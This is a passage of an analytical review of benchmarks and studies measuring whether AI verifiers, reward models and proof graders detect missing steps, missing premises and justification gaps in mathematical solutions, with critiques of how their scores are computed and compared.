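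The human score of 81.6 is based on little data. Three volunteers with bachelor's degrees or equivalent each took three of the nine categories and marked 50 items per category, so it seems that one person marked all the prerequisite items. The score might be below 100 because that person missed errors or because some labels are debatable. It suggests that an educated person can do this task much better than the models could, but mathematicians might well do better still.

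PRMBench groups prerequisite sensitivity with two other categories under "sensitivity", where open PRMs average 69.7, their best result among the benchmark's three groups. That figure hides their average of 54.4 on missing prerequisites, because the group also includes multi-solution consistency, on which they average 95.3. The multi-solution category contains only correct solutions, so a verifier that accepts everything gets full marks.

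It is also unclear how much a high PRM-Score helps in practice. Song and colleagues had PRMs pick the best of eight solutions to each problem, then used Somers' D, which runs from −1 to 1, to measure how well the PRMs' ranking on this task agreed with their ranking by overall PRM-Score. Somers' D was −0.05 in the main comparison, with seven PRMs, and 0.28 in the fuller one, with thirteen PRMs and four sets of problems. Song and colleagues take the mismatch as a sign that PRMs struggle to detect bad reasoning behind right answers. That may be true, but all thirteen PRMs picked right answers between 82.6% and 84.4% of the time, and a ranking based on such small differences is mostly noise.

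### Physics, chemistry and biology

Song and colleagues also made PRMBench-STEM, which applies a similar procedure to 1,619 physics, 1,543 chemistry and 2,342 biology problems. Its solutions are shorter, with about seven steps each, and more than a third of the steps are erroneous, compared with a fifth in the original prerequisite category. The published results cover only open models and include no human baseline.

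Open PRMs average between 52.6 and 54.5 on missing prerequisites in the three sciences, about the same as in mathematics. Open critics average about 44 in the sciences, which isn't comparable to the 51.2 in mathematics. The groups of models differ, and the science data has so many erroneous steps that a verifier that accepts everything gets only about 39, instead of 44.5. Qwen2.5-Math-72B scores between 37.0 and 37.9, so it probably accepted nearly everything, as it did in mathematics.

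The best PRM, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, scored 60.3 in mathematics, 72.9 in physics, 73.1 in chemistry and 75.5 in biology. The larger share of errors in the science problems doesn't explain the higher scores, because if the model had caught errors and raised false alarms at the same rates as in mathematics, its score would have fallen to about 57. Either the planted errors in science were easier to spot, or the model is better at noticing missing conditions there. The first explanation seems more likely, since the model was trained on mathematics.

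### Four kinds of omission in a later benchmark

PRMBench puts every missing premise into one category. Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SOCRATIC-PRMBENCH*, divide errors more finely. They sort reasoning steps into six patterns, such as breaking a problem into parts or deducing a conclusion, and define 20 types of error across them. Four of the 20 are omissions:

- Decomposition incompleteness: the solver splits up the problem but leaves out an important part or condition.
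- Regather incompleteness: the solver collects the relevant facts but leaves out a core definition or principle.
- Premise incompleteness: a deduction leaves out a key condition or constraint.
- Integration incompleteness: the final summary leaves out a crucial earlier conclusion.

Premise incompleteness is the closest to PRMBench's prerequisite sensitivity. (Both papers use the abbreviation "PS", but in the later one it stands for premise *unsoundness*, which means starting from a wrong premise.)

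Li and colleagues illustrate an omission with a differential equation. The solver's plan leaves out substituting a known point to find the constant C, so C stays undetermined and the answer is wrong. The PRM in their example flags a later deduction instead of the faulty plan, the same pattern as in PRMBench's first-error figures.

The benchmark has 2,995 flawed solutions, about 150 for each error type. GPT-4o again inserted the errors, and Gemini 2.5 Pro checked that each solution looked plausible and contained the intended error. It accepted 92.7% of them. On a 10% sample, its verdicts agreed with those of three human annotators 93.3% of the time. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro were also among the models tested, which is not ideal.

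Li and colleagues state that they weight the two components of the PRM-Score at one half each. The figures below are averages of their published scores over the six PRMs and five critic models they tested, with redundancy, which is in the same reasoning pattern, included for comparison.

| Reasoning pattern | Omission, PRMs | Omission, critics | Redundancy, PRMs | Redundancy, critics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
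| Decomposition | 53.4 | 68.2 | 50.0 | 62.2 |
| Regather | 53.1 | 69.0 | 51.3 | 55.9 |
| Deduction (premise) | 54.4 | 71.7 | 57.0 | 68.6 |
| Integration | 58.8 | 76.6 | 56.3 | 60.0 |

Critics detect omissions better than redundancy in all four patterns. PRMs do too, except in deductions, where they detect superfluous premises better than missing ones. Both groups detect omissions best in the final summary. The missing conclusion already appears earlier in the text, so a verifier only has to detect that the solver didn't use it. An omitted definition or sub-problem may appear nowhere in the text, so the verifier has to supply it.

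The critics score between 68.6 and 74.0 on premise incompleteness, higher than any score in PRMBench's prerequisite category. This is not good evidence of progress, because the two tests have different problems and different shares of errors, and older models also score higher on premise incompleteness than in PRMBench. GPT-4o, for example, gets 73.2, compared with 62.5 in PRMBench.

Comparisons within the benchmark are safer. On conclusions that don't follow from correct premises, the newer reasoning models o3-mini (81.4), Gemini 2.5 Pro (83.5) and QwQ-32B (85.2) scored well above GPT-4o (74.5). On premise incompleteness, o3-mini and QwQ-32B led GPT-4o by less than a point, and Gemini 2.5 Pro trailed it by four. So the newer models were better at spotting bad deductions but not noticeably better at spotting missing premises, unless GPT-4o had an advantage on errors it had written itself.

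Li and colleagues also told GPT-4o to modify the question, adjust steps or add new ones, and to make sure the result led to a wrong answer. A verifier could therefore do well on both benchmarks and still fail to notice that a line is missing from an otherwise correct solution.

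## Do models notice a deleted step, and can they restore it?

The most direct way to test whether a verifier notices missing steps is to take a correct solution, delete a step and leave the rest alone. Suppose the problem is "Pens come in boxes of 12. Mira buys 5 boxes and gives away 15 pens. How many does she have left?" A full solution is:

- 5 × 12 = 60
- 60 − 15 = 45
- Mira has 45 pens left.

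Without its first line, the solution starts at "60 − 15 = 45". A tester can ask a model whether this solution is acceptable (a verdict), where a step is missing (a location), or what the missing step is (a repair).

The verdict is the hardest of these to interpret. Nothing in the shortened solution is false, and anyone who has read the problem can work out where the 60 comes from. The omission is inferable, so it's reasonable to pass the solution. Deleting almost any step from a correct solution has the same effect, and rarely creates a missing premise, because the writer derived that step from the problem and the earlier lines, and a reader can in principle derive it again.

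### An early "missing step" category

Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning of Large Language Models*, included missing steps in an early test of this kind. (They are a different group from the one that built SOCRATIC-PRMBENCH.) They had GPT-4 turn correct solutions to word problems into 1,800 wrong ones, each with one error from a list of nine types. In 200 of these, the error was a missing necessary step.

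The main results cover six models from 2023 and early 2024. When asked for the type of error, the models reported some error in 76% of the missing-step solutions, on average, but called it a missing step in only 2.9%. Across all nine error types, they named the right type 21.5% of the time on average. In 348 classifications of missing-step solutions from one set of problems, GPT-3.5 chose "calculation error" 132 times and "missing step" 4 times. It rarely chose "missing step" for any kind of solution, doing so in only 10 of 3,359 classifications. Moving that label to the top of the list in the prompt didn't help.

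A model can notice that something is wrong without naming the missing step. The models located the faulty step in 32.0% of the missing-step solutions, close to their 33.7% average for all error types. GPT-4 recognised an error in 93.5% of the missing-step solutions.

"Calculation error" may also have been a fair description in many cases. GPT-4 had to make each solution wrong, so a solution to the pen problem might have skipped the subtraction and answered 60. A model can reject that answer by solving the problem itself, without checking for a missing step. The main tests also contained only faulty solutions, so a model that labelled every solution wrong would have got a perfect detection score. A cleaner test keeps the right answer and includes intact solutions for comparison.

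### Verdicts on shortened solutions

Madiraju (2026), in *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, ran a test with both features. Most of the paper is about how models treat unsupported premises in questions, but one experiment has them judge solutions. Madiraju took worked solutions to grade-school word problems and made two altered versions, one with a required step deleted and one with a plausible but made-up supporting fact, and asked four models whether the answer follows. The models are small by current standards, with about 2 billion to 26 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The table shows how often each model marked a solution as invalid, out of 150 items.

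| Judge | Intact | Step deleted | Fact invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E2B (about 2 billion) | 3.3% | 22.0% | 21.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.0% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.0% | 8.0% | 7.3% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 2.0% | 4.7% | 29.3% |

The judges therefore passed between 78% and 99% of the solutions with a deleted step. The largest judge flagged 7 of them, compared with 3 intact solutions, a difference that could easily be due to chance. It flagged 44 of the 150 solutions with an invented fact, so it could reject a solution. Madiraju had expected judges to be more lenient towards invented facts than towards gaps, but this judge was more lenient towards gaps.

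He does not claim that the judges can't see missing steps, because he had asked them whether the answer follows, not whether the solution shows every step. He considers a pass defensible if the judge can infer the deleted step from the rest. In his view, the pass rates measure insensitivity to omitted steps and do not by themselves show that judges accept invalid reasoning.

This caveat can reverse the ranking of the judges. If the deletions were harmless, the 26B model was the best of the four, since it accepted nearly all of them and caught the most invented facts. The 2B model's 22% would then be mostly false alarms. If the judges should have objected to the deletions, the 2B model was the best at catching them, and the 26B model was hardly better than a judge that never objects.

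Madiraju names two controls that the experiment lacks. The first is a set of solutions that are certainly invalid, such as ones with an arithmetic error. Qwen2.5-3B answered with the single word "VALID" on 148 of 150 items, and it might have done the same for a solution that claimed 5 × 12 = 70. Without such solutions, the experiment can't show whether a small judge misses omissions in particular or accepts almost everything. The second control is an explicit instruction to check that every step is there. If a judge flags deletions only when told to look for them, it can detect them but otherwise does not count them as errors.

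The experiment is also weak evidence about the effect of model size, because it included only one 26B model, which ran in compressed form and on different software from the others. The experiment tested none of the best current models, so it doesn't show how they would behave.

### Finding the place

Asking a model where steps are missing removes some of the ambiguity, because the question makes clear that the task is to look for gaps. *Mind the Gap* tests this with 10,000 items, made like its training data by deleting steps from ScaleQuestMath solutions that had at least six. The process may delete the first step but always keeps the last, which contains the answer. It leaves about a fifth of the solutions whole, so "No missing steps" is sometimes the right answer.

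The prompt describes a mathematics teacher reviewing a solution that may lack one or more steps. For each missing step, the model must name the two consecutive steps it belongs between, then write it. Precision and recall here are computed on the locations, which must match exactly to count.

| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted | 14.2 | 12.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, prompted | 34.0 | 33.6 |
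| CoT-Bridge (7B, trained for this task) | 78.0 | 78.4 |
| Writing a step at every position | 21.0 | 79.6 |

The method in the last row proposes a missing step at every position, so it cannot overlook a gap and its recall should be 100%, not 79.6%. Solutions with no missing steps are probably scored as zero. They make up about a fifth of the total, which is consistent with a maximum of 79.6%.

Precision seems to have the same problem. The paper also reports "redundancy", the share of proposed locations that are wrong, so precision and redundancy should sum to 100%. For CoT-Bridge, redundancy is 1.6% and the sum is only 79.6%. The shortfall would make sense if a model gets zero on both measures when it correctly answers "No missing steps", since it then proposes no location.

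If this reading is right, the trained model, CoT-Bridge, did much better than its recall in the table indicates. Dividing each model's recall by the maximum of 79.6 suggests that CoT-Bridge found about 98% of the gaps, the prompted 72B model about 42% and the prompted 7B model about 15%. The 72B model seems to have proposed no location for about 32% of the solutions, although only about 20% had nothing missing. When it did propose locations, about half were right.

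So even a fairly large general model missed more than half of the gaps when it was looking for them. This supports the view that some of the passes in Madiraju's experiment were real oversights, but only indirectly, because the models and solutions were different and the test counts every deletion as a gap, even if the step was unnecessary.

CoT-Bridge's 98% also calls for some caution, because its training and test solutions both came from one dataset, ScaleQuestMath, and had steps deleted in the same way. The model may have learned how much detail these solutions usually contain, which would be enough to do well on this test but might not help with a proof written in another style.

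### Why writing a step everywhere doesn't work

The method in the last row uses a variant of CoT-Bridge that is given the location of a missing step and only has to write the step. The researchers ran it on every pair of adjacent steps, counting the problem and the first step as a pair. For a solution with eight remaining steps, the method therefore proposes eight locations. If one step is missing, one of those locations is right, so recall is 100% and precision is 12.5%, but the output doesn't show where the gap is.

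The researchers tried generating a step everywhere and then filtering out the unnecessary ones by text similarity, with stricter and stricter thresholds. Precision peaked at 24.8%, by which point recall had already fallen to 59.2%. At the next stricter threshold, precision fell to 19.3% and recall to 30.2%.

A language model can nearly always write something plausible between two lines, so its ability to add a step is not evidence that one was missing. Between "60 − 15 = 45" and "Mira has 45 pens left", it could add "After giving away 15 pens, she has 45." That sentence is true and relevant, but nothing was missing. The trivial filler "if P then s" has a similar problem, because it closes the gap in any argument.

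*Mind the Gap* also scores the restored steps, using BERTScore, which measures how similar two texts are in meaning. The paper combines this score with recall, giving 76.2 for CoT-Bridge and 31.1 for the prompted 72B model. Dividing these by recall gives average similarities of about 0.97 and 0.93 where the models located the gap correctly. By this measure, both models wrote something close to the original step once they had found the gap, so most of the difference between them was in finding it. But BERTScore is a poor test of whether a step is mathematically correct. A correct step, "5 × 12 = 60", and a wrong one, "5 × 12 = 70", would probably get nearly the same score.

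### Filling a gap that a program can check

*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) avoids this problem by using proofs simple enough for a program to check every step. Its benchmark, ProofGrid, has a gap-filling task in equational logic, where each step replaces part of an expression using one of the given equations. The symbols have no meaning, so a model can't recall the answer from a textbook.

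Here is a much smaller problem of the same kind. The equations are:

- E1: f(X) = g(X, b)
- E2: g(a, X) = h(X)

X can stand for any expression. The proof starts with f(a), then has a gap, and continues with h(b), citing E2. The missing line is g(a, b), which follows from f(a) by E1 when X is a. E2 then turns g(a, b) into h(b) when X is b.

Suppose the line after the gap is k(b) instead. No equation contains k, so no sequence of steps can produce that line. The model should return an empty list, which is how the benchmark represents a gap that cannot be filled. Such a gap is the closest thing in this setting to a missing premise, because nothing the solver may use supports the transition.

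The real problems are far bigger: the 200 proofs average about 19 steps, the gaps average about 12, and each problem comes with about 25 equations. A model may use the equations in either direction, but each step may cite at most two, so it cannot fill the whole gap in one line. Only 7 of the 200 gaps cannot be filled.

The table gives the accuracy of 16 of the 24 models, and the number of gaps that each declared unfillable.

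| Model | Accuracy | Declared unfillable (7 really are) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82% | 17 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 62% | 14 |
| GPT-5.2 | 61% | 47 |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 86 |
| GPT-5.1 | 49% | 95 |
| Grok 4 | 48% | 96 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 41% | 71 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40% | 89 |
| o3 | 32% | 96 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 27% | 133 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18% | 68 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 6% | 157 |
| GPT-4o | 3% | 17 |
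| Llama 3.1 405B | 3% | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1% | 60 |
| Grok 3 | 1% | 6 |

The other eight models scored between 3% and 17%. A program that always answered "cannot be filled" would get 3.5%, which is more than GPT-4.1 or Grok 3 scored. Among the top models, Gemini improved from 40% to 82% in two versions, so newer models may well score higher.

Models with similar scores failed in different ways. GPT-5.1 got about 98 problems right. At most 7 of those can be unfillable gaps, so at least about 91 of the 105 fillers it wrote were correct. Its main weakness was giving up on gaps it should have filled. Gemini 3 Pro rarely gave up, but at least about 62 of its 186 fillers were wrong. A verifier that behaved like GPT-5.1 would reject many sound steps because it couldn't find the derivation. One that behaved like Gemini 3 Pro would accept bad steps on the strength of wrong fillers, unless a program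 checked the fillers.

Many models did not distinguish between failing to find a way to fill a gap and the gap being impossible to fill. DeepSeek-V3.1 labeled 157 gaps unfillable, at least 150 of them wrongly, with a median confidence of 4 on a scale from 1 to 5. Arkoudas and Batzoglou report that the explanations often cited the complexity of the problem as if it were evidence that no solution exists. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better in one explanation they quote. It wrote that it had not found a path but that one might exist, and it returned the empty list with low confidence.

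Stated confidence could in principle separate these two situations, but it was unreliable for most models. The researchers converted the five levels into probabilities and compared them with how often the answers were right. The average error was 12 to 13 percentage points for GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, and above 20 points for every other model. When GPT-5.2 gave the highest confidence level, its accuracy was within one point of the 95% that level stood for.

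Even the ten best models became much less accurate as the gaps got longer or the list of equations grew, and accuracy across all models was close to zero when both were long. Gemini 3 Pro's longest correct filler had 35 steps, for a gap of 23 steps in a problem with 46 equations, but that was an outlier.

Supplying a missing *reason* is much easier than supplying missing steps, as another ProofGrid task shows. The model sees every line of a proof but not the equations that justify them, and has to name those equations or report that a line doesn't follow. GPT-5.2 got 99% of the lines right, and every line right in 94% of the proofs, compared with 61% on gap-filling. Weaker models mostly erred by naming the wrong equation for a valid line. Arkoudas and Batzoglou suspect that the models pick an equation that resembles the change without checking that it produces exactly the next line.

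These results measure only how well models fill gaps, not whether they notice them, because the benchmark marks every gap with two question marks. It also has only 7 unfillable gaps, too few to show much about how well a model recognises that a gap can't be filled.

### Telling blindness apart from charity

A judge that passes a solution with a deleted step may have overlooked the gap, or it may have noticed the gap, filled it in and decided it was harmless. An experiment could separate these explanations by varying both whether a reader can infer the missing step and whether the judge's question is "Does the answer follow?" or "Does the solution show every step?"

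The pen problem shows how to build the items. The shortened solution is "60 − 15 = 45, so Mira has 45 pens left." In the inferable version, the problem states that pens come in boxes of 12. In the non-inferable version, it states only that pens come in boxes, so nothing supports the number 60. Both versions use the same solution, word for word, so a difference in verdicts can't come from the solution's style or length.

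Four kinds of verifier would then give different patterns of answers:

| Verifier | Inferable: "Does it follow?" | Inferable: "Every step shown?" | Not inferable: "Does it follow?" | Not inferable: "Every step shown?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notices gaps and judges them well | Yes | No | No | No |
| Doesn't notice gaps | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Notices gaps but assumes whatever is needed | Yes | No | Yes | No |
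| Accepts only what is on the page | No | No | No | No |

If Madiraju's deleted steps were inferable, as most steps in word problems are, his deletion experiment covers only the first column of answers. Three of the four verifiers answer "Yes" in that column, including the best one and the blind one, so a high pass rate doesn't distinguish them. The second column shows whether a verifier notices the omission. The third shows whether it can tell a harmless gap from a damaging one, which matters most in practice.

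The experiment would also need to ask both questions about intact solutions and about solutions with a plain arithmetic error. Without these controls, a verifier that always answers "No" would seem very strict, and one that always answers "Yes" would seem to miss only gaps, even though it would miss any error.

"Every step" needs a definition too, since people disagree about how much detail is enough. For word problems, the prompt could state that every number in a calculation must appear in the problem or be the result of an earlier line. By that rule, the shortened solution is incomplete because it uses 60, which is neither given in the problem nor calculated earlier. A program could use the rule to check most of the labels.

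Removing "of 12" makes the problem unsolvable. A verifier that starts by trying to solve it would fail, and might answer "No" without checking the solution for a gap. Some items should therefore lack a condition but still have a definite right answer. For example, if the solution says "x² = 3x, so x = 3", the problem could either state that x is positive or leave this out. The equation can be solved either way, but without the condition the solution misses x = 0.

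A test on proofs would also need items whose deleted step is true and derivable, but only with substantial work. For these, the verifier would need a third answer, "Not shown", which corresponds to the "incomplete" verdict described earlier.

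## Which gaps in a mathematical proof count as errors, and do graders catch them?

A test that offers "Not shown" as an answer needs a rule for when to use it. Competition judges and referees face the same decision whenever a proof skips something, and they can often rely on habit. Researchers who study proofs written by language models need many graders, some of them models, to apply the same standard, so several groups have written down which omissions they accept.

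### Rules for what a proof may leave out

*The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) contains 5,062 proofs that six language models wrote for 1,010 competition problems. Human judges, who had either competed at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) or reached the last stages of selection for it, marked each proof as correct or incorrect.

Under their guidelines, a proof is correct if it would earn at least five marks out of seven. Skipping a step that follows without much reasoning or manual work costs about one mark, and so does missing a special case that is easy to settle. Other omissions make the whole proof incorrect:

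- calling a step trivial when it isn't immediately obvious
- leaving out heavy algebra, even if the writer has outlined the method
- extending a pattern to all cases without proving that it continues
- citing a theorem that a quick search doesn't turn up (one with a Wikipedia article is fine).

The models that wrote the proofs had stricter instructions. The prompt told them not to skip computation steps, to explain why each transformation is allowed, and to use only well-known results. It also warned them that if they left a step unexplained, the judge would assume they couldn't explain it.

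The judges' guidelines contain the same presumption. The text alone can't show why a writer omitted a step, so Dekoninck and colleagues tell judges to assume that a model that breaks the rule against skipping doesn't know how to derive the step. This seems sensible for language models, which rarely say when they can't solve a problem. In more than 1,700 incorrect solutions, the models did so only 114 times. But the presumption is hard to reconcile with the one-mark penalty for easy steps, because a judge who applied it literally would fail every proof that skips anything.

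*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter standard, with experts labeling each step. A step that relies on an earlier claim gets no credit unless the writer has justified that claim and applied it properly. Any step derived from an earlier mistake is also marked incorrect, even if the reasoning from there on is sound.

In *Not All Proofs Are Equal*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026) check a proof's completeness separately from its final answer. They use one prompt to have a model check whether the final answer matches the answer key, and another to have a model check whether each step follows from the problem, a previous step or a standard mathematical fact. The model has to decide which facts are standard.

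*QEDBench* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) has two rubrics for each of its university-level problems. Under the expert rubric, a writer may omit whatever is trivial to a specialist. Under the course rubric, graders look for step-by-step derivations, as a lecturer marking homework might, and penalise advanced theorems used without derivation.

### One proof under two rules

Suppose the problem is to find every positive whole number n for which n⁴ + 4 is prime, and someone submits this:

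> n⁴ + 4 = (n² + 2n + 2)(n² − 2n + 2). If n > 1, both factors are greater than 1, so n⁴ + 4 is not prime. The answer is n = 1.

The answer is right and every statement is true, but the writer has left out three things. The first is the multiplication:

(n² + 2 + 2n)(n² + 2 − 2n) = (n² + 2)² − (2n)² = n⁴ + 4n² + 4 − 4n² = n⁴ + 4.

The second is why the smaller factor is greater than 1, namely that n² − 2n + 2 = (n − 1)² + 1. The third is a check that n = 1 works, since 1 + 4 = 5.

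A lenient grader could pass the proof under the Open Proof Corpus guidelines for judges. The multiplication is short, and the version of the guidelines for model judges explicitly permits skipping shorter computations. The bound on the smaller factor takes one line. The proof might lose a mark for not checking n = 1, but it would still pass with six out of seven.

A strict grader could instead enforce the instructions the writers received, which forbid skipping computation steps. The first line skips one, so this grader would fail the proof, even though the two graders agree about all the mathematics.

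Even under the lenient rule, two judges could apply the same guidelines faithfully and reach different verdicts. A grader who takes off one mark for each of the three omissions gives four out of seven, which is a fail. But the guidelines for model judges allow a judge to waive a penalty depending on severity and context.

The lenient grader also has more work to do. Suppose the writer had made a sign error and written the second factor as n² − 2n − 2. For n = 2 the product would be 10 × (−2) = −20 instead of 20, so the factorisation would be false. The strict grader rejects both versions because the computation is missing. The lenient grader has to multiply out the brackets to know which version to accept, and a lenient model that skips this check would pass both.

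### When a missing justification is fatal

A justification gap is a claim that is true but unproved (the earlier "incomplete" verdict), while a critical error is a claim that is false or doesn't follow (the "fails" verdict). Either can appear as a claim stated without a reason, so a grader has to try to supply the reason before deciding which it is.

In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) had experts grade 435 model-written proofs of 145 competition problems on a scale from 0 to 7, using a separate marking scheme for each problem. One of these schemes shows how many points a proof can lose for different gaps. It covers a problem from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad about a polynomial P of degree n with real coefficients, no repeated roots and P(0) ≠ 0. For some k less than n, every real polynomial of degree k that divides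 P has at least one coefficient equal to zero. The task is to prove that P has a root that is not a real number.

The reference solution argues by contradiction, assuming that all the roots are real. It starts by also assuming that n = k + 1, which loses no generality. For any k + 1 of the roots, the product of the corresponding factors of P is a polynomial whose divisors also divide P, so it meets the same conditions. A proof that omits this explanation can still get six marks.

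Later, the solution has two equations of the form

r₁b + c = 0 and r₂b + c = 0,

where −r₁ and −r₂ are roots of P, and concludes that b = c = 0. Subtracting one equation from the other gives (r₁ − r₂)b = 0, so b must be zero only if r₁ ≠ r₂. The problem rules out repeated roots, so the condition is available, and failing to use it costs one mark. If the problem had allowed repeated roots, the same line would contain a critical error.

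A contestant might write "without loss of generality, all the roots are positive", but nothing in the problem allows this, so the proof covers only a special case. Assuming positive roots makes the rest easy, because multiplying the factors for any k of them gives a polynomial whose coefficients alternate in sign. None of those coefficients is zero, which contradicts the assumption about P.

Neither proof gives a reason for its assumption. A grader who deducts one mark for this would give the second proof six out of seven, when it deserves almost no marks. A grader who rejects any proof with an unexplained assumption would reject the first, which is nearly complete.

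### How far do human graders agree?

Andersen's interviews showed some disagreement about which gaps are acceptable, but agreement can be fairly high when graders follow written rules. Dekoninck and colleagues had about a tenth of their proofs graded by two judges, who agreed on 90.4% of them. Since 43% of all the proofs were correct, two judges who each marked 43% of proofs correct at random would agree about 51% of the time.

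To estimate how often a single judge is wrong, Dekoninck and colleagues assume that judges make mistakes independently and at the same rate p. Two judges then agree if both are right or both are wrong, so

(1 − p)² + p² = 0.904,

which gives a p of about 5%. A coordinator reviewed the disagreements and found that most of them arose because one judge had overlooked an error, not because the judges read the rules differently.

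The judges' agreement doesn't show that mathematicians share a standard. The judges had detailed guidelines, which the researchers refined after a trial with about 300 proofs, and a shared channel for settling doubtful cases. After the first several hundred proofs, they usually also saw the language model o4-mini's list of possible problems, including logical gaps and missing steps. Two judges who see the same list may agree more often than two who work alone. Dekoninck and colleagues checked whether the lists moved the judges' verdicts closer to o4-mini's and found no significant change, but they didn't test whether the lists made the judges agree more with each other.

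Graders have more room to disagree on a finer scale. Ma and colleagues had more than one expert grade 41% of their proofs, and the scores were within one mark of each other in 87.5% of cases. In the other 12.5%, experts using the same marking scheme differed by at least two marks out of seven. A model can't be expected to agree with human graders much more closely than they agree with each other.

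### How good are models' verdicts on whole proofs?

Dekoninck and colleagues tested models as judges on 292 proofs, of which 36% were correct. GPT-5 agreed with the human verdict in 89.3% of cases, with a margin of error of 3.5 points either way, which makes it about as good as a second human judge. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed in 85.4% of cases, Claude Sonnet 4 in 70.6% and GPT-4.1 in 61.4%. A judge that rejected every proof would have been right 64% of the time, more often than GPT-4.1.

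In a further comparison, three of the four models were least accurate on proofs they had written themselves. Results were also weaker on university-level problems. On 560 solutions to problems from the Putnam undergraduate competition, GPT-5 scored 83.6% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 70.9%.

Gonzalez and colleagues tested newer judges on this kind of mathematics. Five models each tried to solve 272 problems from ten subjects at upper-undergraduate and early graduate level, and 48 experts spent more than 1,000 hours grading the solutions. The experts could give 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 0.9 or 1, and a proof passed with 0.9 or more. A score of 0.9 is meant for proofs whose only faults are in the exposition. Gonzalez and colleagues describe many of the proofs at 0.75 as plausible and well structured but with a few subtle, fatal gaps, so the pass mark roughly separates harmless omissions from harmful ones.

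Seven models then graded the same proofs, and the table shows results for three of those models. The figures marked "about" are calculated from the published ones. The last row, included for comparison, uses no model.

| Judge | Proofs passed | Flawed proofs passed | Sound proofs failed | Verdicts that differ from the experts' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 67.7% | | | |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 38.0% | about 9% | about 18% |
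| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2% | 39.6% | 12.3% | about 21% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2% | 74.8% | about 2% | about 26% |
| Passes everything | 100% | 100% | 0% | about 32% |

DeepSeek-V3 has the pass rate closest to the experts', which Gonzalez and colleagues call the best alignment. The rates are close partly because its mistakes cancel out, since it passes many flawed proofs and fails a fair number of sound ones. It disagrees with the experts more often than GPT-5.2 Pro does. Llama 4 Maverick is only a little better than a judge that passes every proof.

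Even GPT-5.2 Pro passed 38% of the proofs that the experts failed. Those proofs failed for various reasons, so this isn't a miss rate for gaps alone. The model's scores had a correlation of 0.69 with the experts' and differed from them by 0.13 on average.

Petrov and colleagues got more direct evidence about gaps by looking at what their completeness check got wrong. The check runs on GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model cheap enough to use on thousands of solutions. They combined its verdicts with the final-answer check and compared the results with those of the stronger GPT-5.4 on 200 solutions. The two disagreed on 17. After reading these, the researchers sided with GPT-5.4 on 13 and with the combined checks on 4.

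The cheaper check didn't fail often, but in 10 of its 13 mistakes it accepted a solution that omitted an important step, which is the flaw it is meant to catch. Most of these solutions used a method that could plausibly have led to a correct proof if the writer had completed it. In two other mistakes, the check wrongly rejected solutions that reused an earlier argument without spelling out the analogy.

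From these results, Petrov and colleagues estimate that the whole procedure is 93.5% accurate. The true figure may be lower, because they read only the solutions on which the two models disagreed and so would have missed any gap that both models wrongly accepted.

The test also shows that a grader's accuracy can fall sharply on new proofs. A small judge that Dekoninck and colleagues trained on the Open Proof Corpus scored 83.8% on their own test but 71.5% on Petrov and colleagues' 200 solutions. Petrov and colleagues think the newer set is harder and that stronger models write more convincing wrong proofs.

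The number of gaps in a proof depends partly on the prompt. When Petrov and colleagues pressed models to be very concise, the share of solutions that passed both checks fell by a median of 10.9 percentage points. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the most accurate model under the ordinary prompt, the share fell by 31.7 points from 93.4%. They attribute such losses to models skipping critical steps or asserting them without proof.

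### Finding the unsupported step

A verdict on a whole proof doesn't show whether the grader found the right fault. Pandit and colleagues test this with 200 solutions to recent Olympiad-level problems, written by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Mathematical experts, most with advanced degrees, spent more than 500 hours labelling the solutions' 1,860 steps, and marked 1,080 correct and 780 incorrect.

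A mistake also makes every step that depends on it incorrect, so the 780 labels represent far fewer separate mistakes. The rule especially penalizes long solutions. More than half of Claude Sonnet 4's steps were correct, but only 4 of its 72 solutions were correct throughout.

The researchers tested 29 verifiers, including six PRMs. They report the average and harmonic mean of two accuracies, one on correct steps and one on incorrect steps. These figures are enough to calculate the two accuracies, but not to tell which is which. Pandit and colleagues found that weak verifiers marked nearly every step as correct, so the table assumes that the higher accuracy is for correct steps. The last column is the score for finding the first error in a solution, calculated like Zheng and colleagues' F1.

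| Verifier | Correct steps accepted | Incorrect steps caught | Finding the first error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94% | 79% | 69.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88% | 79% | 52.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 95% | 62% | 60.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97% | 44% | 39.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 89% | 22% | 37.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 98% | 14% | 21.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98% | 10% | 2.5 |

GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro catch about four in five incorrect steps, but this probably overstates how well they detect unsupported claims. A verifier that has rejected step 4 can reject steps 5 to 9 just because they build on it, and it gets credit for catching six incorrect steps. Finding the first error is a better test, and on that GPT-5 scores only 69.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 52.5. Both models were also grading some of their own solutions.

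The lowest-scoring verifiers in the table accept almost everything, much as the weaker ones did on PRMBench. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored 78.3 at finding the first error in Zheng and colleagues' collection, but only 37.3 here. Pandit and colleagues attribute such drops to the difficulty of the problems and the strength of the models that wrote the solutions. The change of standard may also matter. Zheng and colleagues were more lenient about missing justifications, so a verifier that applies their standard would lose points here for reasons unrelated to its mathematical ability.

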